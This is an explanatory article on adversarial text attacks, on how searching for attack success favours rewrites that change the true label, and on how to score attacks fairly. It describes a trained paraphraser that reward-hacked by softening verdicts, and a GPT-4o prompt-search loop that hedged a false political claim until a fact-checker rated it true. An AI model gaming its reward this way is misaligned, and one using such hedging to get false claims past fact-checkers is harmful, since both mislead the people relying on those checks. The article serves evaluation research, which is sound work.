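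In their published example, a hotel has 13 rooms for couples and 14 single rooms, and every customer gets a bath that needs 10 ml of bubble bath. The attack changes "works" to "is employed" and "single rooms" to "single accommodations", and the answer is still 400 ml. But "couples" is also a plural noun. If the program had replaced it with "families", the similarity score would barely have changed, but the problem would no longer have a definite answer.

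## Why does searching for a higher success rate favour changed labels?

Attacks often produce many rewrites of each text. Some train the rewriter on its own successes. Others use prompt search, an automatic loop that revises the rewriter's instructions and keeps those that score best. The score is usually the raw attack success rate, often combined with a similarity filter. A good classifier changes its prediction much more often when the true label has changed than when it hasn't, so a rewriter can raise its score by changing more labels. A small test with human readers supports this for a trained paraphraser, but for prompt search it is still mostly an inference.

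### The arithmetic

A constructed model of a two-label task needs only three numbers:

- *c* is the share of rewrites whose true label has changed.
- *a* is the chance that the classifier gives one of these rewrites its new label, which is the correct answer.
- *e* is the chance that the classifier's prediction flips on any other rewrite, which is an error.

The two success rates are then:

raw success = ca + (1 − c)e

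valid success = (1 − c)e

The raw rate rises with *c* whenever *a* is greater than *e*, while the valid rate falls. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.1. If 5% of the rewrites have a changed label, the raw rate is 14% and the valid rate is 9.5%. If 30% have a changed label, the raw rate is 34% and the valid rate is 7%. The attack looks more than twice as strong, although it finds fewer errors.

Label changes also make up a larger share of the successes when the classifier makes fewer errors. In this table, *a* is still 0.9:

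| Error rate (e) | Raw success, c = 5% | Raw success, c = 30% | Label changes among successes, c = 5% | Label changes among successes, c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 48% | 14% | 56% |
| 10% | 14% | 34% | 32% | 79% |
| 2% | 6.4% | 28.4% | 70% | 95% |

Doubling the last-row classifier's error rate on faithful paraphrases would raise the rewriter's success rate by less than two percentage points. Changing the label of 30% of the texts instead of 5% would raise it by 22 points.

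The assumption that *a* is greater than *e* is realistic. Mozes and colleagues' results for human attackers imply that the classifier changed its prediction on about 80% of the reviews whose sentiment had changed and 38% of the others.

The model leaves out ambiguous rewrites, but the same reasoning applies to them. If the classifier's prediction flips on half of the ambiguous rewrites and on 10% of the faithful ones, a rewriter can also raise its success rate by being vague.

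### How good does a filter have to be?

Now suppose that a filter passes a share *f* of the rewrites with a changed label and a share *p* of the others, and that a discarded rewrite counts as a failed attack. The raw rate becomes:

raw success = cfa + (1 − c)pe

Changing more labels raises the raw rate as long as *f* is above *pe*/*a*, and lowers it if *f* is below that. With *a* at 0.9, *e* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.8, the threshold is about 9%. For changed labels to lower the raw rate, the filter would have to accept 80% of the faithful rewrites but fewer than about 9% of those with a changed label.

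A filter that lets through 20% of the changed labels removes most of them, but as *c* goes from 5% to 30%, the raw rate still rises from 8.5% to 11%, while the valid rate falls from 7.6% to 5.6%. If the classifier's error rate is only 2%, *f* has to be below 1.8% to keep the raw rate from rising with *c*. Similarity scores are unlikely to be this selective, since a one-word change that reverses the meaning can score higher than a faithful paraphrase.

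These formulas assume that *a* and *e* stay the same as *c* rises, but a search may also find wording that misleads the classifier, which raises *e* and the valid rate. The formulas also assume that, within each group of rewrites, passing the filter is unrelated to flipping the prediction. But a similarity filter tends to pass small edits, and a classifier may not change its prediction after a small edit, even one that reverses the meaning. Then *a* would be lower among the rewrites that pass, and the incentive would be weaker.

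The model also gives every text the same error rate, which probably understates the problem when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose instead that 20 texts in every 100 are easy targets. The classifier mislabels half of the faithful rewrites of these texts and none of the faithful rewrites of the other 80, so the overall error rate is still 10%. With *c* at 5%, one attempt per text gives a raw rate of 14%, and label changes make up about a third of the successes. After ten attempts per text, the raw rate is about 50%, and the share from label changes is 63%. By then the attack has succeeded on nearly all the easy texts, and it can succeed on the rest only by changing the label.

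### Training a paraphraser to succeed

Testing this incentive directly requires readers to label rewrites from before and after the search. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They started with a language model that already paraphrased sentences, then used reinforcement learning to make it better at generating attacks. Reinforcement learning gives each output a numerical reward and makes the model more likely to produce outputs that received high rewards.

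The reward depended on how far the paraphrase lowered the classifier's confidence in the original label. It reached its maximum when confidence had dropped by about 29 percentage points, so a complete reversal earned no more than that. A paraphrase earned nothing unless it passed five automatic checks:

- A model that detects contradictions had to put the chance of a contradiction with the original below 20%.
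- The cosine similarity of the two sentences had to be at least 0.8.
- A grammar model had to judge the paraphrase acceptable.
- Its length had to be within 30 characters of the original's.
- It could not begin or end with a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless", unless the original did.

A separate penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original way of paraphrasing.

Roth and colleagues use the contradiction check to enforce what they call "label invariance", but a label can change without a contradiction. In an invented example, "Sales fell to €50 million" becomes "Sales were €50 million". The second statement doesn't contradict the first, but it no longer reports bad news, so the correct label changes from negative to neutral.

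The researchers tested the model on Financial PhraseBank, which contains short extracts from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative. The model wrote 48 paraphrases of each extract, and the attack succeeded if at least one passed the checks and changed the prediction. With beam search, a method that keeps the most probable wordings as it builds a sentence, training raised the success rate from 11.3% to 88.1%.

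Three of the researchers then judged whether successful paraphrases had kept the original sentiment, without knowing which method had written them. They used a more varied form of beam search for this test, so its success rates are slightly different:

| Rewriter | Raw success | Label kept in successful rewrites | Originals in the human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 13.2% | 100% | 18 |
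| Paraphraser after training | About 80% | 59% | 41 |
| Strongest word-level attack | 91.2% | 50% | 41 |

Training made the paraphraser succeed about six times as often, but the share of its successes that kept the label fell from 100% to 59%. The automatic checks did not prevent this drop. The word-level attack had to pass the same checks and kept the label slightly less often than the trained paraphraser, so the problem isn't limited to trained models.

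The valid attack success rate also seems to have risen. Multiplying the two columns gives about 13% before training and 47% after, so roughly half of the gain in success rate would be real errors by the classifier. This estimate is rough because the success rate counts originals, while the readers judged individual rewrites, often several per original. Still, it suggests that training taught the paraphraser both to mislead the classifier and to change the label.

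The comparison is also biased, because the untrained paraphraser had succeeded on only 18 of the 41 originals. Its perfect score comes from texts on which a faithful paraphrase was enough, whereas the trained model also had to attack the 23 harder ones. These may account for some of the fall to 59%, like the 80 texts in the constructed example that could be flipped only by changing the label. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few originals and the only readers were co-authors.

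The published rewrites include both kinds of success. In one extract, net sales "decreased" to €49.8 million from €59.9 million. The trained model wrote that they "were limited to" the lower figure, and the classifier's answer changed from negative to neutral. The rewrite keeps both figures and still describes a fall in sales, so the classifier's new answer is a real error.

Roth and colleagues also list the kinds of rewrites they saw during training, using a review that says a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". Under "contradictions", the film does hit the bull's-eye. Under "sentence truncation", the review stops before its verdict. Some of these rewrites broke the rules and would have received no reward, so the list does not show how many contradictions were allowed. They describe some of the behaviour as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead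 of doing the intended task.

The rule against "however" and "nonetheless" was added because the model had been using such phrases to soften its paraphrases. Even with the rule, the model still weakened verdicts in similar ways. For a review that complains of "unlikable characters", seven of the eight published beam-search candidates end with "but there is something". Most readers would probably still call these candidates negative, even though the ending suggests some unstated praise.

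Another test used questions labelled by the type of answer they need. In a question about getting technical information, two word-level attacks changed "How can I get" to "When can I get", and the classifier changed its label from "description" to "numeric". The new label looks correct, because the answer to a "when" question is a date, but both attacks counted as successes. The trained paraphraser changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", which is arguably a request for directions instead of a location. The classifier labelled the new question "abbreviation", which is wrong for either version.

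### Changing what the search rewards

In an earlier experiment, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared several objectives at roughly the same attack strength. Their paper, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, describes a model trained to reproduce short Yelp reviews with changes that would fool a sentiment classifier. The model's training objective combined three aims: reproduce the original words, keep the average meaning of the words close, and lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

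The first version worked almost entirely on negative reviews, where the classifier's accuracy fell to 28.4%, while accuracy on positive reviews stayed at 99.8%. Xu and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to add positive words to everything. Nobody labelled this version's output, but adding praise to a complaint is an obvious way to change its true label.

They then tried four other versions, each of which left the classifier with an accuracy of 74–77%. Two annotators labelled a small sample from each:

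| Version of the training | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Could not judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pressure on positive and negative reviews | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Aim for an uncertain classifier | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Also use word vectors that separate antonyms | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Also copy most of the original words | 68% | 2% | 30% |

The second version aimed to make the classifier, for example, 60% confident in the wrong label rather than completely confident. Xu and colleagues introduced this change because their model tended to produce texts that the classifier confidently assigned to the opposite sentiment. Aiming for a narrow mistake reduces the incentive to reverse the whole review. The second version also dropped the equal pressure on both kinds of review, so the lower confidence target may not explain all of the rise from 12% to 46%.

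The classifier's accuracy was nearly the same in all four rows, even though the share of reviews that kept their original sentiment ranged from 12% to 68%. Most of the loss in the first row came from text that the annotators could not judge, and only 8% of the reviews had clearly reversed in sentiment. Searching for a higher success rate can therefore damage a label by making the text confusing, as well as by changing its meaning.

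In a separate test, crowdworkers found that the last version preserved sentiment more often than TextFooler and HotFlip did. A model trained to attack therefore need not change more labels than word swapping does, if its training objective discourages label changes.

### When the classifier is hard to fool

The arithmetic implies that label changes will make up a larger share of the successes against a more robust classifier, which has a smaller *e*. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found something similar with images in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. Strong attacks on classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes tended to produce images that people would also see as something else, while attacks on ordinary classifiers mostly left the picture recognisable.

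The explanation uses a simplified task in which one strong feature matches the true label about 90% of the time, and many other features each give a weak hint. An ordinary classifier adds up the weak hints, so an attacker can change the total by shifting each one slightly, without touching the strong feature. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attacker has to change that feature, and the true label tends to change with it.

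Addepalli and colleagues give the example of an altered picture of a frog that starts to look like a deer. Their main paper supports its case with a theoretical argument and example images rather than counts of human labels. They also report an indirect sign of label changes from robust training, which trains a classifier to give altered images their original labels. When one such method doubled the permitted change to each pixel, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81% to 65%. They attribute drops like this to the conflict created when the classifier must label a picture a frog even though it now looks partly like a deer.

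The result carries over to text only if the robust classifier relies on what determines the label. A classifier can also resist attacks by ignoring too much. The BERT models that Chen, Ji and Evans trained to ignore synonym substitutions became worse at detecting antonym substitutions, so *a* fell along with *e*. An attacker would gain less from reversing a review's sentiment against such a classifier.

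### Revising the instructions

Prompt search changes only the rewriter's instructions and leaves its internal settings alone. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) and *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describe a system that works this way. Both report the same experiment with the same figures, so they count as one piece of evidence.

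The system attacks automatic fact-checkers, which look up evidence about a claim and then label it true or false. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim. If the attempt fails, another copy analyzes the failure and revises the first copy's instructions. The loop allows ten attempts per claim, and its only feedback is the fact-checker's verdict and the rewrite's scores on several automatic checks.

The researchers used 500 political statements from LIAR-New, a dataset based on the ratings of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They compared fixed instructions with two kinds of revision, one based on the last attempt and the other on all earlier attempts:

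| Fact-checker | Fixed instructions | Revised from the last attempt | Revised from all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% |

Revising the instructions helped most against ICL, a research system that combines web search with the language model Qwen2-VL-72B, where it raised the attack's success rate from 20.11% to 30.35%. The version with fixed instructions also had ten attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the difference. All the results come from a single run with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how robust current fact-checkers are.

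ClaimBuster's figures need separate treatment because this older system often answered that it did not have enough information about a reworded claim, and the researchers counted that as an incorrect verdict. Failing to find the evidence is a weakness, but it is different from calling a false claim true. The answer could even be right if the rewrite had become too vague to check.

To count as a success, a rewrite had to flip the verdict and pass four checks. Its cosine similarity with the original had to be at least 0.61 and its BERTScore at least 0.77. GPT-4o had to classify the core claim as unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini had to classify the text as coherent.

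The researchers chose the thresholds using three people's judgements of 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. With those thresholds and the two GPT checks, the filter accepted none of the rewrites that the people had rejected. In the formula, this would make *f* zero and remove the incentive. But the researchers chose the thresholds to avoid such mistakes on these same pairs, so the filter would probably do worse on new ones. The search also looks for rewrites that pass the filter, which gives it many chances to find the filter's mistakes.

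The 2025 paper says that human evaluation studies validated the meaning of its rewrites. The 2026 paper is more cautious and acknowledges that the human evaluators did not judge any successful attacks. They also decided only whether two texts made the same core claim, under instructions that allowed differences in style and level of detail. They did not judge whether a fact-checker should give both texts the same verdict.

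We don't know whether revising the instructions changed more labels. Roth and colleagues had readers judge rewrites from before and after training. A matching test here would have readers label successful rewrites from the fixed and the revised instructions, but neither paper reports such labels. The extra ten points against ICL could come entirely from fact-checker errors, or partly from claims whose correct verdict had changed.

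The effect may be weaker in a prompt search than in training, because the loop makes at most ten attempts per claim and is instructed to keep the meaning the same. Training can adjust a model thousands of times, and its reward may be the only thing that preserves the meaning. But a prompt search still selects for changed verdicts, and after repeated failures it can prompt for more ambiguity.

The 2025 paper follows one claim through this process. The original statement, which the dataset labels false, says that Senator Raphael Warnock voted with President Biden "to slash Medicare spending". The first rewrite says that he aligned with Biden to reduce Medicare funding significantly, and the fact-checker still classified it as false. The instructions were then revised to require more and more uncertainty in the wording. The final version only suggests that Warnock voted alongside Biden, "a decision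 some interpret as potentially affecting Medicare spending reduction". The fact-checker classified this version as true.

### Is a hedged false claim still false?

Hedging words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially" were more characteristic of the successful rewrites than of the originals. The rewrites were also 28–54% longer on average and harder to read. This analysis covers only successful rewrites from the version that revised its instructions using all earlier attempts, so it doesn't show whether revision increased the hedging.

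Bethany and colleagues regard these changes as "stylistic rather than semantic" and point out that the average BERTScore was about 0.84 to 0.86, well above the minimum. These scores show that similarity did not collapse, but BERTScore can remain high when a few words change the claim. The GPT-4o check is more relevant, though the model was judging rewrites by another copy of itself, and a model can make mistakes when judging labels.

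The researchers have a good argument for their view. Someone who says that a politician "reportedly" took a bribe still spreads the accusation, and a fact-checker may reasonably judge whether the accusation is true rather than whether it was reported. If the task is defined this way, hedging a false claim leaves its label unchanged, and a fact-checker that accepts the hedged claim has made an error.

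If the task is to judge what the sentence literally asserts, hedging can change the label, because a weaker claim is easier to satisfy. "The bridge is unsafe" may be false while "Some residents think the bridge may be unsafe" is true. Hedging can make a false statement true, but it can't normally do the reverse. Most of the statements in LIAR-New are vulnerable to this change, since 1,663 of the 1,957 count as false.

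The published examples differ in how much they weaken the claim:

- One statement says that "they" passed the flu off as COVID-19. The rewrite says that there is a narrative suggesting this. Such a narrative can exist even if nobody passed off anything, so "true" may be the correct verdict on the rewrite.
- Another says that a law backed by Virginia Democrats barred sheriffs from having military equipment. In the rewrite, the law has become a proposal that they "should be restricted" from having it. A fact-checker would have to look for different evidence.
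- A third says that Harvard pays no taxes on its endowment. The rewrite says that the endowment is exempt from taxes. This is nearly the same claim in more formal language, so the changed verdict looks like a real error.

The dataset's cutoff makes it easier for a false claim to become true. PolitiFact's ratings have six levels, and the researchers counted "half-true", "mostly true" and "true" as true. A rewrite that moves a claim from "mostly false" to "half-true" therefore makes it count as true, even if it is still partly inaccurate. In the full dataset, 237 statements are rated "mostly false", and a single hedge might be enough to move some of them over the cutoff. The 359 statements with the lowest rating, "pants on fire", would need a much larger change.

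The researchers also tested a defence in which GPT-4o simplified each rewrite before the fact-checker saw it. The simplifier had to keep the exact meaning but remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers. This cut the attack's success against ICL from 30.35% to 10.57%, and against Perplexity from 19.95% to 10.43%. One explanation is that complicated wording had confused the fact-checkers. Another is that the hedges had changed the claim, and removing them restored its original meaning. Readers could help separate these explanations by labelling the same rewrites before and after simplification.

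## How can the label be checked and the attack scored fairly?

Asking competent readers is the most reliable way to check whether a rewrite has kept its label. Because this is slow, researchers often use a model instead. They then need to know how often the model is wrong and correct the result for those errors.

### Asking readers for the label

Readers should get the task's definition of each label and the rewrite, but not the original, its label or the classifier's prediction. Someone who knows that the original was negative will more easily find a complaint in "The film is unhurried, and its ending will not work for everyone," while knowing that the classifier answered "positive" may make them more inclined to judge it positive. For the same reason, nobody should label two versions of the same text.

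Readers also need to be able to answer "unclear" instead of guessing. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues asked readers to choose the best label and, optionally, any others that fitted. This helps distinguish texts that support two labels from texts that make no sense.

Researchers should decide how to count the votes before they see them. With five readers, for example, the label might count as kept if at least four choose the original, changed if at least four choose the same new label, and ambiguous otherwise. AdvGLUE used the same four-vote minimum but did not separate changed texts from ambiguous ones.

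Finally, the readers should also label some unaltered texts, mixed in at random, as a baseline for their errors. In Wang and colleagues' study, readers labelled rewrites from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They gave every rewrite, from all ten combinations of model and method, a label different from the recorded one. That is hard to believe, since their agreement with each other across the study was only moderate. The researchers suspect that the inserted keywords swayed them. If the readers had also labelled unaltered pairs, it would be clearer whether they often disagreed with the recorded labels anyway.

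### What a side-by-side comparison measures

Many studies show readers the original next to the altered text. Lei and colleagues did this when they tested their attack, PLAT, on Yelp reviews. Sixty volunteers saw each original with its sentiment, and an altered version with the changes in bold. They decided whether any change reversed the sentiment "of the modified part".

In one review, the rival attack CLARE changed "I love this place" to "I hate this place". A volunteer who answers the question as asked should say that the sentiment has been reversed. But the rest of the review says that the writer loves everything there except one rice dish, and it praises the burgers and the owner. Someone who saw only the altered review might well call it positive, or suspect a typing error. The comparison measures how the edit changed one phrase, even though the label applies to the whole text.

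Readers who see the original can also miss a label change, because they may fill in what the rewrite left out. For example, GPT-3.5's paraphrase of the ski-mask joke left out the robbery, so it makes much more sense to someone who has just read the original.

Once readers have labelled the rewrite alone, researchers can still usefully show them the original and ask what changed. For fact-checking, readers may have to compare the two claims, since they can't tell from the wording whether a claim is true.

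### Automatic checks

A natural language inference model estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An attack can use such a model as a filter, discarding any rewrite that the model classifies as contradicting the original. This should catch plain reversals, but Chen, Ji and Evans fooled such models more than half the time by swapping in a single antonym. The filter also misses many rewrites that only soften the verdict, as it did in Roth and colleagues' experiment.

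A stricter check requires the original and the rewrite to imply each other. This catches many omissions and additions, but it also rejects some correctly labeled rewrites, such as the version of the negative film review that calls the film loud instead of slow.

PLAT's filter instead looks for evidence of the label itself. The attack picks out the phrases that most affect the classifier's prediction, removes one, and has the language model BART suggest up to 5,000 replacements. Another model, RoBERTa, has learned to predict missing words separately for each class, such as positive and negative reviews. For a replacement with words z₁ to zₘ, PLAT calculates a likelihood for each label y:

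L(y) = P(z₁ | rest of the text, y) × … × P(zₘ | rest of the text, y)

It then divides the likelihood for the original label by the highest likelihood for any other label:

R = L(original label) / highest L(other label)

PLAT keeps the replacement only if R is at least 1. Suppose "fully" replaces "never" in the negative film review, and RoBERTa gives "fully" a probability of 0.002 for negative reviews and 0.010 for positive ones. R is then 0.2, so PLAT discards the replacement.

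In the volunteers' side-by-side test, 77.1% of PLAT's successful rewrites passed, compared with 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for MAYA, an attack that paraphrases parts of a sentence. Fewer than 40% of PLAT's rewrites kept their meaning, so a check on meaning would have rejected many with an acceptable label. For example, PLAT changed "Excellent food at this out of the way place" to "I had nothing but fun at this out of the way place", which is still positive but no longer mentions the food.

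R only measures how typical a phrase is of each class, so the filter can miss a change in the overall verdict. The filter also needs many labelled examples, and it may share the victim classifier's mistakes if both models learned from the same reviews. It would then reject some of the phrases that mislead the classifier.

Zhou and colleagues built AVLLM, a small language model that scores how well a rewrite preserves the original's meaning and gives reasons. They ran three word-substitution attacks on film reviews, Yelp reviews and news stories. GPT-4 compared about 13,700 altered texts with their originals, with the changed words marked, and wrote a short analysis followed by a score from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning). They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to produce similar analyses and scores. For example, changing "little enthusiasm" to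 "much enthusiasm" earns a 1, while changing "a solid job" to "a solid labor" earns a 4.

They compared the scores with those of human raters:

| Scores compared | Identical | Within one point | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVLLM and people | 86% | 99% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 and people | 72% | 99% | 0.28 |
| AVLLM and GPT-4 | 66% | 97% | 0.39 |

The 99% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it counts scores within one point of each other. In the main tests, the average score for every attack was below 3, and a judge that always answered 2 would be within one point of every 1, 2 and 3. A one-point difference can also decide whether a rewrite passes. The human raters were five of the paper's authors, who used the same instructions as GPT-4. AVLLM also scores meaning, so it can give a low score to a rewrite that has kept its label.

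### Choosing a judge

Wang and colleagues tested how a judge's relationship to the rewriter affects the judge's reliability. Judges from a pool of 15 models labelled the study's counterfactual examples. Some judges were the rewriter itself or came from the same model family. Others had the same architecture and size as the rewriter but had learned from a stronger model's outputs. The rest were unrelated to the rewriter, and some of these had been trained on the dataset in question.

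The researchers counted how often each kind of judge came closest to the readers' share of changed labels and divided that by how often it came furthest away. Unrelated models that weren't trained on the dataset did best, with a ratio of 2.17. Models that had learned from a stronger model scored 0.83, and unrelated models trained on the dataset scored 0.54.

Training on a dataset usually makes a model better at labelling it, and BERT, after training on AG News, was the most accurate of all the models on ordinary stories. But in one set of 45 rewritten stories, readers gave 87% a different topic from the original, while BERT did so for only 16%. BERT may have relied on names and terms that the rewrites kept.

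A judge that resembles the victim classifier is a particular problem when scoring an attack. In the extreme case where the victim is also the judge, every flip would count as a label change, and the valid success rate would always be zero.

Even the best judges were on average 22.78 percentage points away from the readers. Judges usually found more label changes than the readers did on film reviews, and fewer on news stories. If these judges scored an attack without correction, the valid success rate would tend to be too low for sentiment and too high for topics. This could hide or reverse a real difference between the tasks if the true rate is higher for sentiment, and exaggerate it if the true rate is higher for topics.

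These comparisons use overall rates, so a judge could match the readers' rate while flagging the wrong texts. The readers' labels are also an imperfect standard, as the SNLI result suggests.

### Keeping the grader out of the search

A judge that helps an attack find valid rewrites cannot also grade them fairly. Suppose a judge misses 20% of label changes, and its mistakes are independent. If the attack tries ten rewrites that change the label, the chance that at least one gets past the judge is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The search keeps only the rewrites that the judge approves, so grading them with the same judge would give a label preservation rate of 100%.

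Zhou and colleagues tested AVLLM inside four word-substitution attacks and had GPT-4 check the results. These are the averages when a rewrite needed a score of at least 3:

| Dataset | Attack settings | Raw success | Success after GPT-4's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Usual limits | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| MR | AVLLM in the search | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| SST-2 | Usual limits | 85.8% | 19.2% |
| SST-2 | AVLLM in the search | 61.8% | 42.5% |

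Using AVLLM in the search helped more rewrites pass GPT-4's check. But GPT-4 still rejected 28% of the successful attacks on MR and 31% on SST-2, even though AVLLM had approved all of them. In one Yelp review, "it really wasn't worth seeing" became "it almost wasn't needed seeing", which is muddled and may no longer be a complaint.

GPT-4 was not an independent grader either, because AVLLM was trained on its scores. Mistakes that both models make would go unnoticed, so the true proportion of invalid successes could be higher than the measured one. Human readers should give the final grade, or at least a judge that was not used in the search or to train its filter.

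### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose that a separate judge flags a share *p* of the prediction flips as label changes. Two numbers describe its reliability:

- Sensitivity *s* is the share of real label changes that it flags.
- Specificity *t* is the share of preserved texts that it clears.

If the true share of label changes is π, the judge flags:

p = sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π)

The first term covers correct flags and the second covers false alarms. Solving for π gives:

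π = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this formula the same way for medical tests, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

For example, a judge might flag 40% of the flips, catch 80% of label changes and clear 90% of preserved texts. The estimated share of label changes is then (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. Out of 1,000 flips, about 429 would be label changes, and the judge would flag 343 of them. It would also wrongly flag 57 of the other 571, for a total of 400 flags. If the raw success rate is 60%, the valid rate is 60% × (1 − 0.43), or about 34%.

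Taking the judge's 40% at face value would give 36%. The difference is small because the judge's 57 false alarms offset most of the 86 label changes it misses. The errors won't always balance this closely. If the same judge flagged 12% of the flips, the corrected share would be only 3%, since false alarms could account for most of the flags. If it flagged less than 10%, the corrected share would be negative, which would suggest that the error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

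The formula allows only two outcomes, so ambiguous rewrites must be assigned to one of them. One solution is to have the judge flag every rewrite that has not clearly kept its label, and to measure the judge's errors in making that decision.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose there are 600 flips, and researchers estimated *s* and *t* from 100 changed and 100 preserved texts labelled by readers. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the 43% a margin of error of about 9 points, so the valid rate could be from 29% to 40%. With 25 texts of each kind, the range would be 25% to 43%.

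Those 200 human labels might be better used on the flips themselves. If readers labelled 200 randomly chosen flips, the margin would be about 7 points without a judge. Combining their labels with the verdicts of a judge this good, using a method called PPI++, would cut the margin to about 6 points. PPI++ starts with the readers' result for the 200 flips, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of the other 400 than of those 200. In simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), PPI++ also performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was weak.

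### Measuring errors on the right texts

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that the correction needs unbiased estimates of accuracy "for the given application". Here, that means accuracy on the attack's successful rewrites. A judge that easily spots "worst" in place of "best" may miss a hedge or a dropped clause. If its sensitivity is 80% on simple test sentences but 50% on the attack's rewrites, the same 40% flag rate means that 75% of the labels have changed, and the valid rate is 15% instead of the 34% calculated with 80% sensitivity.

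*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in judges that decide whether a model's response is harmful. Judges that scored well on ordinary test data did not reliably score well on responses produced under attack, and the effect depended on the combination of attack and victim model. Although the study did not test label judges, its result is a good reason to measure their error rates separately for each attack and classifier.

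Borrowed error rates are especially risky in comparisons. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J = s + t − 1, the denominator in the correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information about the labels. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the more severe of Fiedler's two case studies, using one model's error rates for both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Someone comparing two attacks, or two classifiers under the same attack, could make the same mistake.

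If a judge flags nothing, no formula can correct its reported rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of customer-transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless there are independent human labels.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) presents the correction well. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The paper reports the counts behind its error rates (GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs) and states its assumption that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs. It calculates the margin of error by resampling whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related. An attack study that counts several rewrites of each text should likewise resample the original texts.

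### What to report

This constructed report covers one attack on two tasks. All but the last row are shares of the attacked texts:

| Result | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: raw success | 60% | 38% |
| Attack: valid success | 33% | 27% |
| Attack: flipped, label changed | 20% | 5% |
| Attack: flipped, ambiguous | 7% | 6% |
| Plain paraphrase: raw success | 14% | 12% |
| Plain paraphrase: valid success | 11% | 9% |
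| Readers' error on originals | 6% | 12% |

The sentiment classifier looks much weaker than the topic classifier on raw success, with a gap of 22 points, but the gap on valid success is only 6 points. If readers resolved every ambiguous rewrite in the attack's favour, valid success on sentiment would rise from 33% to 40%.

The same rewriter produces the plain paraphrases, without prompt search or any instruction to fool a classifier. They need as many attempts per text as the attack gets, and readers should label them too. In this example, the attack's valid success rate is 22 points higher than that of plain paraphrasing on sentiment and 18 points higher on topics.

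Readers' errors matter most when few labels seem to have changed. On topics, readers found a new label in 13% of flips, close to their 12% error rate on unaltered texts, so the attack may have changed almost no topic labels. On sentiment, they found a new label in a third of flips, far more than their 6% error rate could explain.

A full report would also include the number of texts and readers, the voting rule, the margins of error and some randomly chosen rewrites. If readers also label a sample of failed attacks, they can find cases in which the correct label changed but the classifier's prediction stayed the same.

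### Wrong rankings

Skipping these checks can change which attack looks strongest. In a pilot study, Zhou and colleagues had people check the successes of five word-substitution attacks:

| Attack | Raw success | Success after the human check |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% |
| Faster Alzantot | 94.3% | 28.8% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% |

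The order is completely reversed after the check, although PWWS and Faster Alzantot are then nearly tied. The raters judged whether the meaning had survived, so the last column probably understates how many rewrites kept their label.

Removing low-scoring rewrites can also change how classifiers rank. When A2T attacked three classifiers of AG News stories, its raw success rate was 49.1% against ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, 56.2% against BERT, and 59.1% against an LSTM, an older type of network. After Zhou and colleagues removed rewrites that AVLLM scored below 2, the rates were 47.3% for ALBERT, 24.6% for BERT and 31.5% for the LSTM, so ALBERT went from the most robust classifier to the least robust. A story can change its meaning and keep its topic, so the new order isn't necessarily the right one, but someone choosing a classifier from the raw rates alone wouldn't know that the order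 was in doubt.

### Training on the wrong labels

Developers often try to make a classifier more robust by adding successful attacks to its training data with their original labels. In the worked example, 43% of those labels would be wrong. The classifier would learn, for instance, that "The film is unhurried and fully earns its ending" is a negative review. It might then resist the attack better in the next test because it had learned incorrect labels.

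Lei and colleagues provide some direct evidence of harm. They trained classifiers on PLAT's rewrites of Yelp reviews, made with and without its label filter, then tested them on ordinary reviews. Classifiers trained on rewrites alone were 88.8% accurate with the filter and 87.3% without it. Those trained on rewrites and originals together were 89.2% accurate with the filter and 88.6% without it. The differences are small, and the filter may also have improved the rewrites in other ways, but both differences are in the expected direction.

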